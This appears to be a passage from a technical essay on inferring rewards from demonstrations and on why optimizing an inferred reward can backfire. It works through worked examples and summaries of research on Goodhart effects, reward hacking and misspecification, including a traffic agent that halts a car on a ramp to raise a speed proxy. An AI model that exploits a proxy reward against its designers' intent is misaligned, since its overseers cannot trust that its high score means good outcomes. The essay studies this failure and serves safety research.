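If an optimal driver had known of the verge route and declined it, we could infer that 0.8 + 4v ≤ 0, so the verge weight v is at most −0.2. This bound stops the planner from taking that route, but not every route like it. At v = −0.2, a verge route with 6.3 units of progress still has a predicted gain of 0.5, while its true gain is −6.7. Many refusals by a noisy driver would be more informative than an optimal driver's. With β = 1 and v = 0, a noisy driver would take the original verge route on 57% of trips. If the driver never took it in 100 trips, and the other two weights are known,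 v is below about −0.94 with 95% confidence.

None of this follows if the driver could not have taken the route or didn't know about it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person chose from. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

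The same mistake with the smoother route would make the inference useless. If an analyst assumes that an optimal driver declined it, the progress weight p and the jolt weight j must satisfy 0.4p − 0.1j ≤ 0, so j is at least 4p. But the driver's rejection of the fast route requires j ≤ −2p/3. Since p can't be negative, both weights would have to be zero.

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations where a person chose paths across small grids with lava and a robot inferred the weights from the choice. The median loss from a wrong list of the person's options was zero, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The worst results came when the robot's list included the best path but the person could not choose it, and the person also had options missing from the list. The loss then averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, compared with 0.23 and 1.6 when the robot's list included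 everything the person could do. In the worst cases, the person had picked the worst path on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of their preferences.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward a long list of options. Their evidence is weak because they drew most of the lists at random. In their one test with a realistic bias, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot's list was too long, and the loss was 0.67.

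### How uncertain a predicted gain is

As the background section showed, a predicted gain is off by (ŵ − w*)·Δ, the error in the weights times the change in the features. Its standard error follows from this:

variance of the error = Δᵀ Cov(ŵ) Δ = β² ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ / n

standard error = β √( ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ / n )

The first line uses the previous section's formula for the covariance of the estimated weights, under the same assumptions. Σ is again the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals.

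For a single feature, the formula divides the planned change by the feature's standard deviation in the demonstrations. With β = 1 and n = 100, the predicted gain from a change of three standard deviations has a standard error of 0.3. With several features, the standard error also depends on whether the demonstrator varied them in the same combination as the planned change. The previous section's two features have a correlation of 0.99. If a policy raises both by 2, its predicted gain has a standard error of 0.2, but if it raises one by 2 and lowers the other by 2, the standard error is 2.8.

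Suppose the driver made 100 trips at β = 1. Under the true weights, the driver would take the usual route on 59% of trips, the fast one on 36% and the slow one on 5%. The smoother route's gain of 0.5 over the usual route then has a standard error of 0.09, so a planner can rely on it. For the verge route, Σ has no inverse because no demonstrated route touches the verge, so the standard error is infinite.

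Suppose instead that the driver sometimes clipped the verge, giving the verge total a standard deviation of 0.05, unrelated to the other features. The standard error of the verge route's gain would then be 8. The predicted gain of 0.8 and the true gain of −7.2 are one standard error apart, so a prediction error of this size would not be unusual.

### Why maximizing favors overestimates

The standard error applies to a policy that someone picked without looking at the estimates. A planner picks the policy with the highest estimate, and this selection favors policies whose errors happen to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it causes disappointment on average even when every single estimate is unbiased. Write gᵢ for the true gain of policy i and ĝᵢ for an unbiased estimate of it. Then

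E[ max ĝᵢ ] ≥ max E[ ĝᵢ ] = max gᵢ ≥ E[ true gain of the chosen policy ].

The first step holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as every other estimate. The last step holds because no choice can be truly better than the best policy.

Searching over more policies makes the disappointment larger. If every policy's true gain is zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 3 estimates averages 0.85, the highest of 100 averages 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. In a correction published in 2007, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their simulated figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart. This is because a policy that is clearly the best gets chosen whatever the errors are.

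When the reward is inferred, the errors in different policies' predicted values all come from the same ŵ − w*, so they are not independent. The planner tends to choose changes that point along this error. Suppose it can move a distance of 1 in any direction, the true weights have length 1, and each of 20 estimated weights has a standard error of 0.5. The length of ŵ is then about √(1 + 20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.4, which is also the predicted gain. The true gain is about 1/2.4 ≈ 0.4, which is far below the prediction but still positive.

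It gains because it can move equally far in every direction, so errors in its favor and against it roughly cancel. This symmetry is lost when the demonstrator is competent. The driver's verge total is already zero and cannot go lower, so an estimate that makes the verge look worse than it is changes nothing, while one that makes it look better can lead the planner to use it. With a true verge weight of −2 and a standard error of 2, the estimate is above −0.2 about 18% of the time, and the planner then prefers the verge route to the driver's. With ten such routes, each depending on a different weight with an independent error, at least one looks better than the driver's route 87% of the time.

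Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull uncertain values toward a prior expectation. This removes the average disappointment if the prior is right. But a weight the demonstrations leave undetermined stays at the prior mean, so a prior centered on zero gives the verge route a predicted gain of 0.8 again. Such a prior treats good and bad as equally likely, which is a poor assumption about things competent people never do.

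### The largest loss compatible with the demonstrations

Instead of relying on one estimate, an analyst can look for the compatible weights under which a new policy does worst. For an optimal demonstrator and a policy with feature change Δ, this is a linear program:

minimize w·Δ

subject to w·(μ_E − μ_j) ≥ 0 for every alternative j that the demonstrator could have taken,

progress weight = 1, and every weight between −B and B.

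If the minimum is negative, its absolute value is the largest possible loss compared with the demonstrator. Maximizing w·Δ under the same conditions gives the largest possible gain. The table shows the results for B = 10 and also includes a rough shortcut with features (7, 2, 0).

| New route | Change in features | Predicted gain | True gain | Range under compatible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
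| Smoother | (0.4, −0.1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 to 1 |
| Rough shortcut | (2, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −7 to 1 |
| Verge | (0.8, 0, 4) | 0.8 | −7.2 | −39.2 to 40.8 |

The smoother route and the rough shortcut have the same predicted gain, but the driver's choices guarantee only the smoother route's gain. The shortcut is good for this driver and would be terrible for someone who made the same choices but hates jolts six times as much. The verge route's result depends almost entirely on B, which the demonstrations don't determine. Doubling B roughly doubles the largest loss.

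The program also shows what makes a gain certain. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, a change is at least as good as no change under all compatible weights exactly when it is a sum of the differences μ_E − μ_j with multipliers that are not negative. The smoother route passes this test:

(0.4, −0.1, 0) = 0.125 × (−1, −1.5, 0) + 0.175 × (3, 0.5, 0)

The two vectors on the right are the driver's choice minus the fast route and the driver's choice minus the slow route. The smoother route therefore combines trade-offs that the driver has already accepted. No such sum can produce the 4 units of verge, because both vectors are zero in that entry. The rough shortcut would need a negative multiplier.

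With a noisy demonstrator, a confidence region around ŵ takes the place of the inequalities. The lowest gain within it is

ŵ·Δ − c · β √( ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ / n ),

the predicted gain minus c standard errors. To hold with 95% confidence for all policies at once, including one that a planner selected for its high estimate, c must be about 2.4 for two weights and 5.6 for twenty. For the smoother route, which involves only the progress and jolt weights, the lowest gain is about 0.28.

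### Errors in the model of the demonstrator

All these calculations assume that the model of the demonstrator is right, but no such model is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward, and their conclusion was mostly optimistic. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

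Their first theorem is pessimistic. With continuous actions, a demonstrator can be as close as one likes to the assumed model and still lead the learner to badly wrong weights. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny regions around the recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely. Their second theorem excludes such cases and gives a bound:

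average of ‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model

Here, the log-probability of every action must curve downward at a rate of at least c as the weights change in any direction.

This assumption excludes undetermined directions, where the curvature is zero. For a single noisy choice, the curvature is Σ/β², so c is at most the smallest variance in any direction divided by β². With β = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, a smallest standard deviation of 1 limits the error in the weights to 0.14. A smallest standard deviation of 0.05 raises the limit to 2.8, and over four units of verge, an error that large could put the predicted gain off by 11. A choice among three routes provides curvature in at most two directions, so with three weights the bound fails completely. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true weights are unique, and they say that they set the ambiguity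 aside.

Their experiments have the same limit. They simulated people who underestimated randomness or were short-sighted in grid worlds, and people with various flaws in a moon-landing game. They also recorded ten real players of the game. In all these tests, the error in the reward shrank as the model of the person became more accurate. But each test had only one unknown number, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. That number clearly affects behavior, so there was no flat direction to find.

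The results are good evidence that small modeling errors have a limited effect on weights that the demonstrations determine well, but they don't show how far a planner can exploit the error that remains. Hong and colleagues concede that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and the true reward, which is why they bound the error in the weights and not the loss in performance.

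Skalse and Abate reach a harsher conclusion because they require a modeling error to preserve the ranking of all policies, whatever the true reward is. For the standard noisy model, only an error in the temperature meets this requirement. If the learner is wrong about where actions lead or how the demonstrator discounts the future, even the best policy may change. The two findings are compatible because a small average error in the weights can still reverse the ranking of two nearly equal policies.

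### Using an inferred reward under changed dynamics

Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, a reward can fail when the dynamics change, meaning that the same actions lead to different places. Skalse and Abate prove that neither optimal nor noisy demonstrations can guarantee a good result in that case if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both states has the same average as a reward of 50 for one and −50 for the other, so the demonstrator behaves identically under either. If the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the first reward still averages 0 but the second averages 10. In general, they show that whenever the dynamics differ for some action, a reward can fit the old behavior perfectly and give that action any chosen average in the new environment.

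Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the example of a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, 3 for up-right and 1 for down-right, which also averages 1. The two reward functions lead to the same behavior on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first makes it go right and the second makes it go left.

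A longer horizon, represented by a higher discount factor, has a similar effect. Suppose a driver can go straight to a destination or stop at a café on the way, and the reward changes by −90 for arriving at the café and by +100 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, so the driver behaves as before. At γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 99 on arrival, so the changes add 9 to the value of stopping.

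In the strongest version of their result, Skalse and Abate show that two rewards which fit the demonstrations equally well can be as far apart as their distance measure allows, even if the dynamics barely change. This is less serious for most uses than it sounds, because the measure ignores a reward's overall scale and the proof adds ever larger multiples of an undetermined part until it outweighs everything else. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a difference of 10 requires rewards of 5,000 and −5,000. If no reward is larger than M in size, a change in dynamics can alter an action's average immediate reward by at most M times the total change in probabilities. This guarantee depends on M, which, like B in the linear program, must come from a source other than the demonstrations.

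The other way to obtain guarantees is to use demonstrations from several environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which two demonstrators with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics are enough to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics. It also gives conditions under which one demonstrator is enough if the dynamics change only slightly.

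Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what remains when the environments do not cover everything. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they split the error in the weights into a part that at least one of the observed environments can reveal and a part that none can. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss in any new environment is then at most

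D/N + g·B²

where N is the number of demonstrations, D grows with the number of directions that the environments reveal, and B is a limit on the length of the weight vector. The number g measures how strongly behavior in the new environment depends on the unrevealed directions. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. The bound also assumes that the learner keeps the demonstrator's noise, so it does not cover a planner that removes it.

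In one of their experiments, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from up to ten small random environments, and they then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. When the ten environments differed from one another about equally, a reward inferred from a single environment had a worst loss of 0.18. Cycling through all ten reduced this to 0.032, and choosing the most informative environment each time reduced it only slightly further, to 0.029. When some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual, choosing the most informative one helped more, reducing the worst loss from 0.20 with cycling to 0.13.

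Villin and colleagues also tested copying the demonstrator's actions in one environment. Copying had a worst loss of 0.15 in the first setting and 0.20 in the second, compared with 0.18 and 0.24 for the inferred reward. With demonstrations from a single environment, the inferred reward therefore carried over to new environments worse than copied actions did.

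## Predicting how true reward changes as optimization increases

A planner usually reaches its final policy step by step, by training longer or searching more widely, and the true reward can rise for a while before it falls. When the fall begins depends on the shape of the reachable set and the angle between the inferred and true weights.

### Why the true reward turns downward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the Goodhart effect with geometry. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the dot product of this list with the table of rewards, so it is linear in the list, just as w·μ is linear in the feature expectations. The lists that policies can produce form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from policies that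 never randomize. For the earlier grid with six cells and four moves, the polytope has at most 4,096 corners and lies in 18 dimensions. Feature expectations are weighted sums of the entries in these lists, so the feature expectations that policies can reach also form a polytope.

Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the inferred reward fastest (steepest ascent). Inside the polytope, that direction is ŵ, so the true reward also rises as long as the angle θ between ŵ and w* is below 90°. When the path meets a face of the polytope, it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the inferred reward. From there on, the true reward may fall.

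Let n be the vector of length 1 that points straight out of the face, and d the direction in which the path slides:

d = ŵ − (ŵ·n) n

w*·d = w*·ŵ − (ŵ·n)(w*·n)

w*·d < 0 exactly when cos θ < cos a · cos b

The first line removes the part of ŵ that points out of the face. The second gives the rate at which the true reward changes along d. The third divides by the lengths of the two weight vectors, with a as the angle between ŵ and n and b as the angle between w* and n. Since cos b is at most 1, the true reward can fall only if θ is larger than a. A fall is therefore less likely when the error in the direction of the weights is small, and more likely at a face that the path hits almost head-on than at one that it grazes.

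Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the inferred reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. On a face this gain equals ‖ŵ‖ sin a, so the angle a shrinks as the path moves from face to face. The true reward is therefore more likely to start falling at each new turn.

### A case with two features

Suppose the demonstrations determine the weight of one feature well and the weight of another poorly. The true weights are (1, −0.5) and the fit returns (1, 0.2). Compared with the demonstrator, a planner can raise the first feature by up to 2 and the second by up to 10. Steepest ascent then takes this path:

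| Change in features | Inferred gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.04 | 0.9 |
| (2, 0.4) | 2.08 | 1.8 |
| (2, 4) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (2, 10) | 4 | −3 |

The path runs in the direction (1, 0.2) until the first feature reaches its limit at (2, 0.4), where the true gain peaks at 1.8. After that, only the second feature can change, and each unit increase adds 0.2 to the inferred reward and subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. This agrees with the condition above, since the angle between the two weight vectors is 37.9°, which is larger than the 11.3° angle between ŵ and the outward direction (1, 0).

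Up to the peak, 96% of the gain in inferred reward comes from the well-determined feature, and all of the later gain comes from the other feature. Larger problems are likely to behave similarly. A feature that clearly affects the demonstrator's choices tends to get a large weight, so steepest ascent uses it first. A competent demonstrator has usually pursued that feature already, though, which leaves little room for improvement. Once that room is used up, the planner can raise its score only through features whose weights came from chance or from a penalty in the fitting software.

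A better demonstrator shortens the early improvement. If the first feature could rise by only 0.5, the true gain would peak at 0.45 and end at −4.5.

When reward hacking begins depends on how it is defined. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as a policy optimized for a proxy earning less true reward than a base policy. With the demonstrator as the base policy, hacking starts only after (2, 4), although the true reward has been falling since (2, 0.4). The inferred reward rises throughout, so its level doesn't reveal either point, but its slope drops from 1.02 per unit of distance to 0.2 at (2, 0.4).

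The path also depends on the units of the features. If we measure the second feature in units ten times as large, its change ranges from 0 to 1 and the weights become (1, −5) and (1, 2). Steepest ascent now moves mainly along the second feature, so the true gain falls from the start to −4.5, then recovers to −3, the same end point as before. Karwowski and colleagues avoid having to choose units because they measure distance between occupancy measures, which have fixed units. An analyst working with a handful of features can rely on the end point, but not much on the exact position of the peak.

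The true reward may not fall, or may fall only slightly, in several cases. If the true weight of the second feature were positive, both rewards would rise to the end. If the second feature had almost no room to change, the true reward could fall only slightly. If θ is smaller than a at every face the path meets, the true reward can't fall. When θ is above 90°, the true reward falls from the first step, so there is a loss but no Goodhart effect in the sense of a rise followed by a fall.

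### Which kind of Goodhart's law this is

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. The regressional variant is essentially the optimizer's curse from the previous section. In the extremal variant, the relation between measure and goal holds under ordinary conditions but breaks down at extreme values. The causal variant occurs when the measure and goal are only correlated, so changing the measure does not advance the goal. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends.

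The two-feature case is mainly an example of extremal Goodhart. Near the demonstrator, the first feature dominates both the true and learned rewards, so they rise together. Far away, they move in opposite directions, because the feature that can still change is a different one, even though the weights are the same everywhere. Regressional Goodhart also matters because it makes planners more likely to rely on weights that the fit happened to set too high.

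### How often the true reward falls

To see how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small decision problems: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with a noisy policy, lowering its temperature in steps and recording the true reward at each step.

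In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, true reward peaked and then dropped. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger drops, as the geometry predicts. A longer horizon made drops slightly larger, and the number of states made no clear difference.

The 19.3% figure applies to this way of generating proxies, so it does not estimate how often real projects go wrong. It also counts drops of any size. In follow-up runs that varied one property of the problems at a time, the average drop was mostly below 3% of the range between the worst and best possible true reward, counting runs without a drop as zero.

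In these experiments, problems with more actions had very slightly smaller drops. This seems to conflict with the previous section, where extra actions made undetermined weights dangerous. But here the extra actions were present from the start and the proxy's errors were random, which is different from a planner gaining an option that the demonstrator never had, with a weight that no demonstration could reveal.

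### When to stop

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Suppose someone knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the inferred and the true weights. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a step from one policy to the next can lower the reward under some weights within that angle exactly when

inferred reward gained / distance moved < sin θ · ‖ŵ‖.

A planner that stops before the first such step is guaranteed to avoid the Goodhart effect. On a face, the left side equals ‖ŵ‖ sin a, so the planner stops when a is smaller than θ, which is the condition given above under which true reward can fall.

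In the two-feature case, the threshold is sin(37.9°) · 1.02 ≈ 0.63. The slope is 1.02 on the first stretch, which is above the threshold, so the planner continues. After (2, 0.4) the slope is 0.2, which is below it, so the planner stops at the peak.

The rule protects against every weight vector within the angle θ, though most of them may be harmless. If the true weights were (1, 0.5), which are closer to ŵ than the weights in the example, stopping at (2, 0.4) would earn 2.2, while continuing to (2, 10) would earn 7. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it usually stopped short of the reward available from optimizing to the end. The average loss ranged from 10% of the true reward in the random problems to 44% in the grids with a cliff. Losses varied widely between runs. In the random problems the median loss was about 0.1%, and in some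 runs stopping early earned more than continuing.

If the stated limit on the angle is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. With any limit below 11.3°, the planner in the two-feature case never stops early and ends at −3. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the amount of training data, or from an expensive evaluation of the true reward such as expert judgment. More data doesn't help along an undetermined direction, so a limit high enough to preserve the guarantee may be close to 90°. The planner would then have to stop at almost the first face it meets.

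A reader of the researchers' blog post on the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar complaint. He gave the example of a proxy that rewards moving right in the video game Mario. Optimizing this proxy at first also makes the character more likely to fall into a pit, so a cautious planner that considers the possibility that the true reward favors falling would have to stop before the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a limit on the angle excludes such opposed rewards. This is right if someone can justify the limit, but demonstrations alone often don't provide enough information to do so.

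John Wentworth raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. He argued that Goodhart's law is about generalization and not approximation. If an inferred reward U′ is within ε of the true reward U for every option, then its best option x′ is nearly as good as the truly best option x*:

U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The outer steps each replace one reward with the other, which loses at most ε, and the middle step holds because x′ has the highest inferred reward. The total loss can therefore exceed 2ε only if the approximation fails in some region. Wentworth's example is the British reward for dead snakes, which stopped reflecting what officials wanted once people began farming snakes.

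One of the paper's authors replied that two rewards can look close on the behavior seen so far even when the angle between them, which counts all states and actions equally, is large. Both are true in the two-feature case, where the inferred and true gains differ by only 0.28 at (2, 0.4) but by 7 at (2, 10). The angle describes the error in the weights, but how badly the reward generalizes also depends on how far the planner can move in the direction of that error.

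The geometric account also assumes that training roughly follows steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues expect this to hold for most methods, but another commenter thought language model training was very different. The evidence so far comes from problems small enough to solve exactly. The predicted end point is more reliable than the predicted path, because any method that fully maximizes the inferred reward reaches it.

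### Why no imperfect reward is completely safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some policy scores higher than another under one reward but lower under the other. It proves that when planners can choose from all policies, including randomized ones, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. So if a designer's weights rank policies differently from the true reward, and neither reward is constant, some change of policy will score higher under those weights while lowering the true reward.

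For weighted sums of features, it is easy to construct a misleading direction whenever the reachable set has volume:

d = ŵ/‖ŵ‖ − w*/‖w*‖

ŵ·d = ‖ŵ‖ (1 − cos θ) > 0

w*·d = −‖w*‖ (1 − cos θ) < 0

The last two lines hold for any nonzero angle θ, so a small step along d from a policy in the interior of the reachable set raises the inferred reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that excluding bad policies doesn't prevent this, since the result still holds among policies within any fixed distance of the highest proxy reward.

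The situation is different if a planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner, but it gets a reward only for the attic and the bedroom. Among the eight possible combinations, a truly worse one never earns more reward than a better one. If the robot gets a reward for the attic alone, however, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a harmless proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But for some true rewards, no such proxy is a simplification, which would change the true ranking only by treating some unequal policies as equal.

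Even the harmless case can go wrong if the robot acts randomly. A robot that cleans the attic on a random 60% of days and does nothing on the others gets an average reward of 0.6 per day. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets 0, even though the owner would prefer it.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that any inferred reward that does not rank policies exactly right allows some change that raises the inferred reward but lowers the true reward, whether or not the planner uses steepest ascent. The theorem does not establish how large the harm would be or how likely a planner is to find such a change. Its definition of hackability also includes policies with a low inferred reward and a high true reward, which a planner would rarely reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. Because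 their result rules out an unconditional guarantee, any assurance has to come from limits on the policies or on how hard the planner optimizes.

### Missing features and wrong trade-offs

Undetermined weights belong to features that the designer listed, but the designer may also omit a feature, and the planner then treats it as if its weight were zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in a model where all features are good but compete for limited resources.

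In their example, a system recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The system's reward includes only the first two. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true value of 16, and moves resources evenly from the last two quantities to the first two. The true value rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls. If no quantity can fall below zero, the system ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), with a true value of 14.1, lower than at the start.

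Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. They also gave conditions under which optimizing any incomplete reward eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing feature must be able to fall very low. If the weights are fixed and the reachable set is bounded, the size of the set limits the loss.

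In the two-feature case, leaving out the second feature would have been better than giving it the wrong weight. The inferred weights would be (1, 0), steepest ascent would stop at (2, 0), and the true gain would be 2. A missing feature does harm when the planner has to sacrifice it to get something else, but an undetermined weight with the wrong sign can do harm even without such a conflict, because the planner pushes the feature in the wrong direction.

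An analyst can look for undetermined weights with the methods described earlier, such as computing the kernel of the Hessian or the range of compatible values, but these methods can't detect features that were left out of the reward model. A planner that is cautious about every weight can therefore still do harm by changing something that nobody thought to measure.

A proxy that values every feature people care about, with the right signs, can still be unsafe if it trades those features off at the wrong rates. An option is Pareto-efficient if no feature can rise without another falling. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved that if people value some Pareto-efficient option at η or less, some proxy of this kind pushes the true value to η or lower in the limit of strong optimization.

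In one example from Cross and colleagues, the true reward is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. If the two features must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 25, the highest possible true reward is 11.2, and the option that maximizes the proxy earns a true reward of 8.9. A proxy with almost all its weight on b leads to an option near (0, 5), where the true reward is about 5. Correct signs keep the planner among efficient options, which the two-feature case does not guarantee. Cross and colleagues show only that such bad proxies exist, and they say explicitly that they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

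### Tests with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do worse on imperfect rewards. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by giving their neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of these five, it fell suddenly, when the agent switched to a different strategy.

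In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp because merging slows the more numerous cars already on the road. Stopping the car raised the average speed, even though that car never finished its commute.

Four of the proxies that Pan and colleagues tested had the right features but the wrong weights, which makes them the closest match to undetermined weights. Enlarging the network lowered the true reward for only one of them, which penalized lane changes too little. The true reward did not fall for two others, one that penalized acceleration too little and one that penalized health costs too little. The fourth, in the Atari game, gave too little weight to smooth movement. Its true reward did not fall with larger networks, but with longer training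 it rose and then fell. Pan and colleagues also found that a car with finer control over its acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

These results suggest that more optimization can turn a useful reward into a harmful one, and that the outcome depends on which kind of capability grows. They are weaker evidence about undetermined weights, because Pan and colleagues chose weights that were too small rather than weights with the wrong sign. The experiments also used only a few hand-made proxies and networks that were small by later standards, so the counts don't give a failure rate for current systems. The next section covers language models, where researchers have measured the same pattern with learned rewards.

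### When there are very many possible outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a reward would have to convey about what people want before a very capable agent could safely maximize it. An outcome in their model might be everything that happens to a company's software over several years. They call an outcome attainable to the extent that a capable agent could bring it about, and measure information in bits. Their main theorem states that a safe reward needs at least

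(1 / attainability) × KL divergence between the safe success rate and the uninformed one

bits of information about the true reward. The attainability is that of the easiest outcome to bring about, averaged over possible environments. The two success rates stand for the lowest acceptable true reward and for roughly what an agent earns when it maximizes an arbitrary reward.

If these rates are 0.5 and 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, a safe reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte and no great obstacle. With an attainability of one in a million billion, it needs at least 290 terabytes. The requirement grows as attainability falls because any single good outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the reward has to identify a good alternative for each of the many situations that might arise.

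The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so you learn nothing about one from learning another. A reward that is a weighted sum of known features doesn't fit this assumption, because the same weights determine the reward of every outcome. In the earlier study of taxi drivers, 22 weights assign a value to every possible route, and storing them would take only 704 bits at 32 bits each. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes within a group share the same reward, and argue that the requirement could remain very large. But this version still assumes that the groups are independent, so it doesn't cover weighted sums either.

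The result is therefore most relevant where the feature list is least reliable. If a planner can reach outcomes that differ in ways nobody has listed, the known weights are little help in evaluating those outcomes, and the independence assumption becomes more plausible. Determining the weights is enough when a few features capture what matters.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, that a limited amount of optimization can help. They consider an agent that maximizes

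λ × proxy reward − KL divergence from a baseline policy,

where a larger λ means stronger optimization. Their baseline policies use no information about the environment or the true reward. If some of the best ones turn out better than others, then for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a value of λ for which the agent beats the baseline. This fits the rise before the fall in the two-feature case. The theorem doesn't say how to find that λ, so it supports limiting optimization without telling anyone where the limit should be.

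### Whether a true reward is needed

All these explanations compare a proxy with a true reward, which assumes that each person has one fixed set of weights. One can object that people have no such "true values", because what we call someone's preferences depends on how we model their choices and mistakes, and several models may be equally reasonable. Many cases can also be explained without this comparison. If a programmer rewards points in a boat race and the boat drives in circles collecting them, the programmer wrongly predicted what the boat would do.

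The objection doesn't apply to Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, because they chose the true reward themselves. It is a serious objection for real people, but the geometric argument doesn't require a single true reward. We can instead consider all the weights that a person would accept as a fair description of their priorities, and check whether each step of optimization is an improvement under all of them. In the two-feature case, if these weights are (1, v) for every v between −0.5 and 0.2, the steps up to (2, 0.4) are an improvement under all of them. Every later step is an improvement if v is positive and a loss if v is negative.

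The planner is then no longer acting on anything the person's behavior showed, and we can say this without knowing which v is true. This reply does not settle which weights belong in the set. Different models of the person can give different sets, and if a model wrongly excludes all negative values of v, every step up to (2, 10) will look like an improvement.

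## Recognizing the same failure in reward models for language models

Developers of language models also infer a reward from people's choices and then look for behavior that scores highly on it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as the same kind of problem as learning from a driver. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), so each action has only one possible outcome. The reward is the only missing part, because nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is.

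### From comparisons to weights

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person, the labeler, picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that turns a prompt and an answer into a score, to many such comparisons. They usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats everything below that layer as a fixed list of features φ. The score is then w·φ, a weighted sum like the driver's reward, except that nobody chose or named the features.

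The standard model of the labeler, the Bradley–Terry model, is the noisy choice rule from the background section with two options and a temperature of 1:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(w·φ(A)) / [ exp(w·φ(A)) + exp(w·φ(B)) ]

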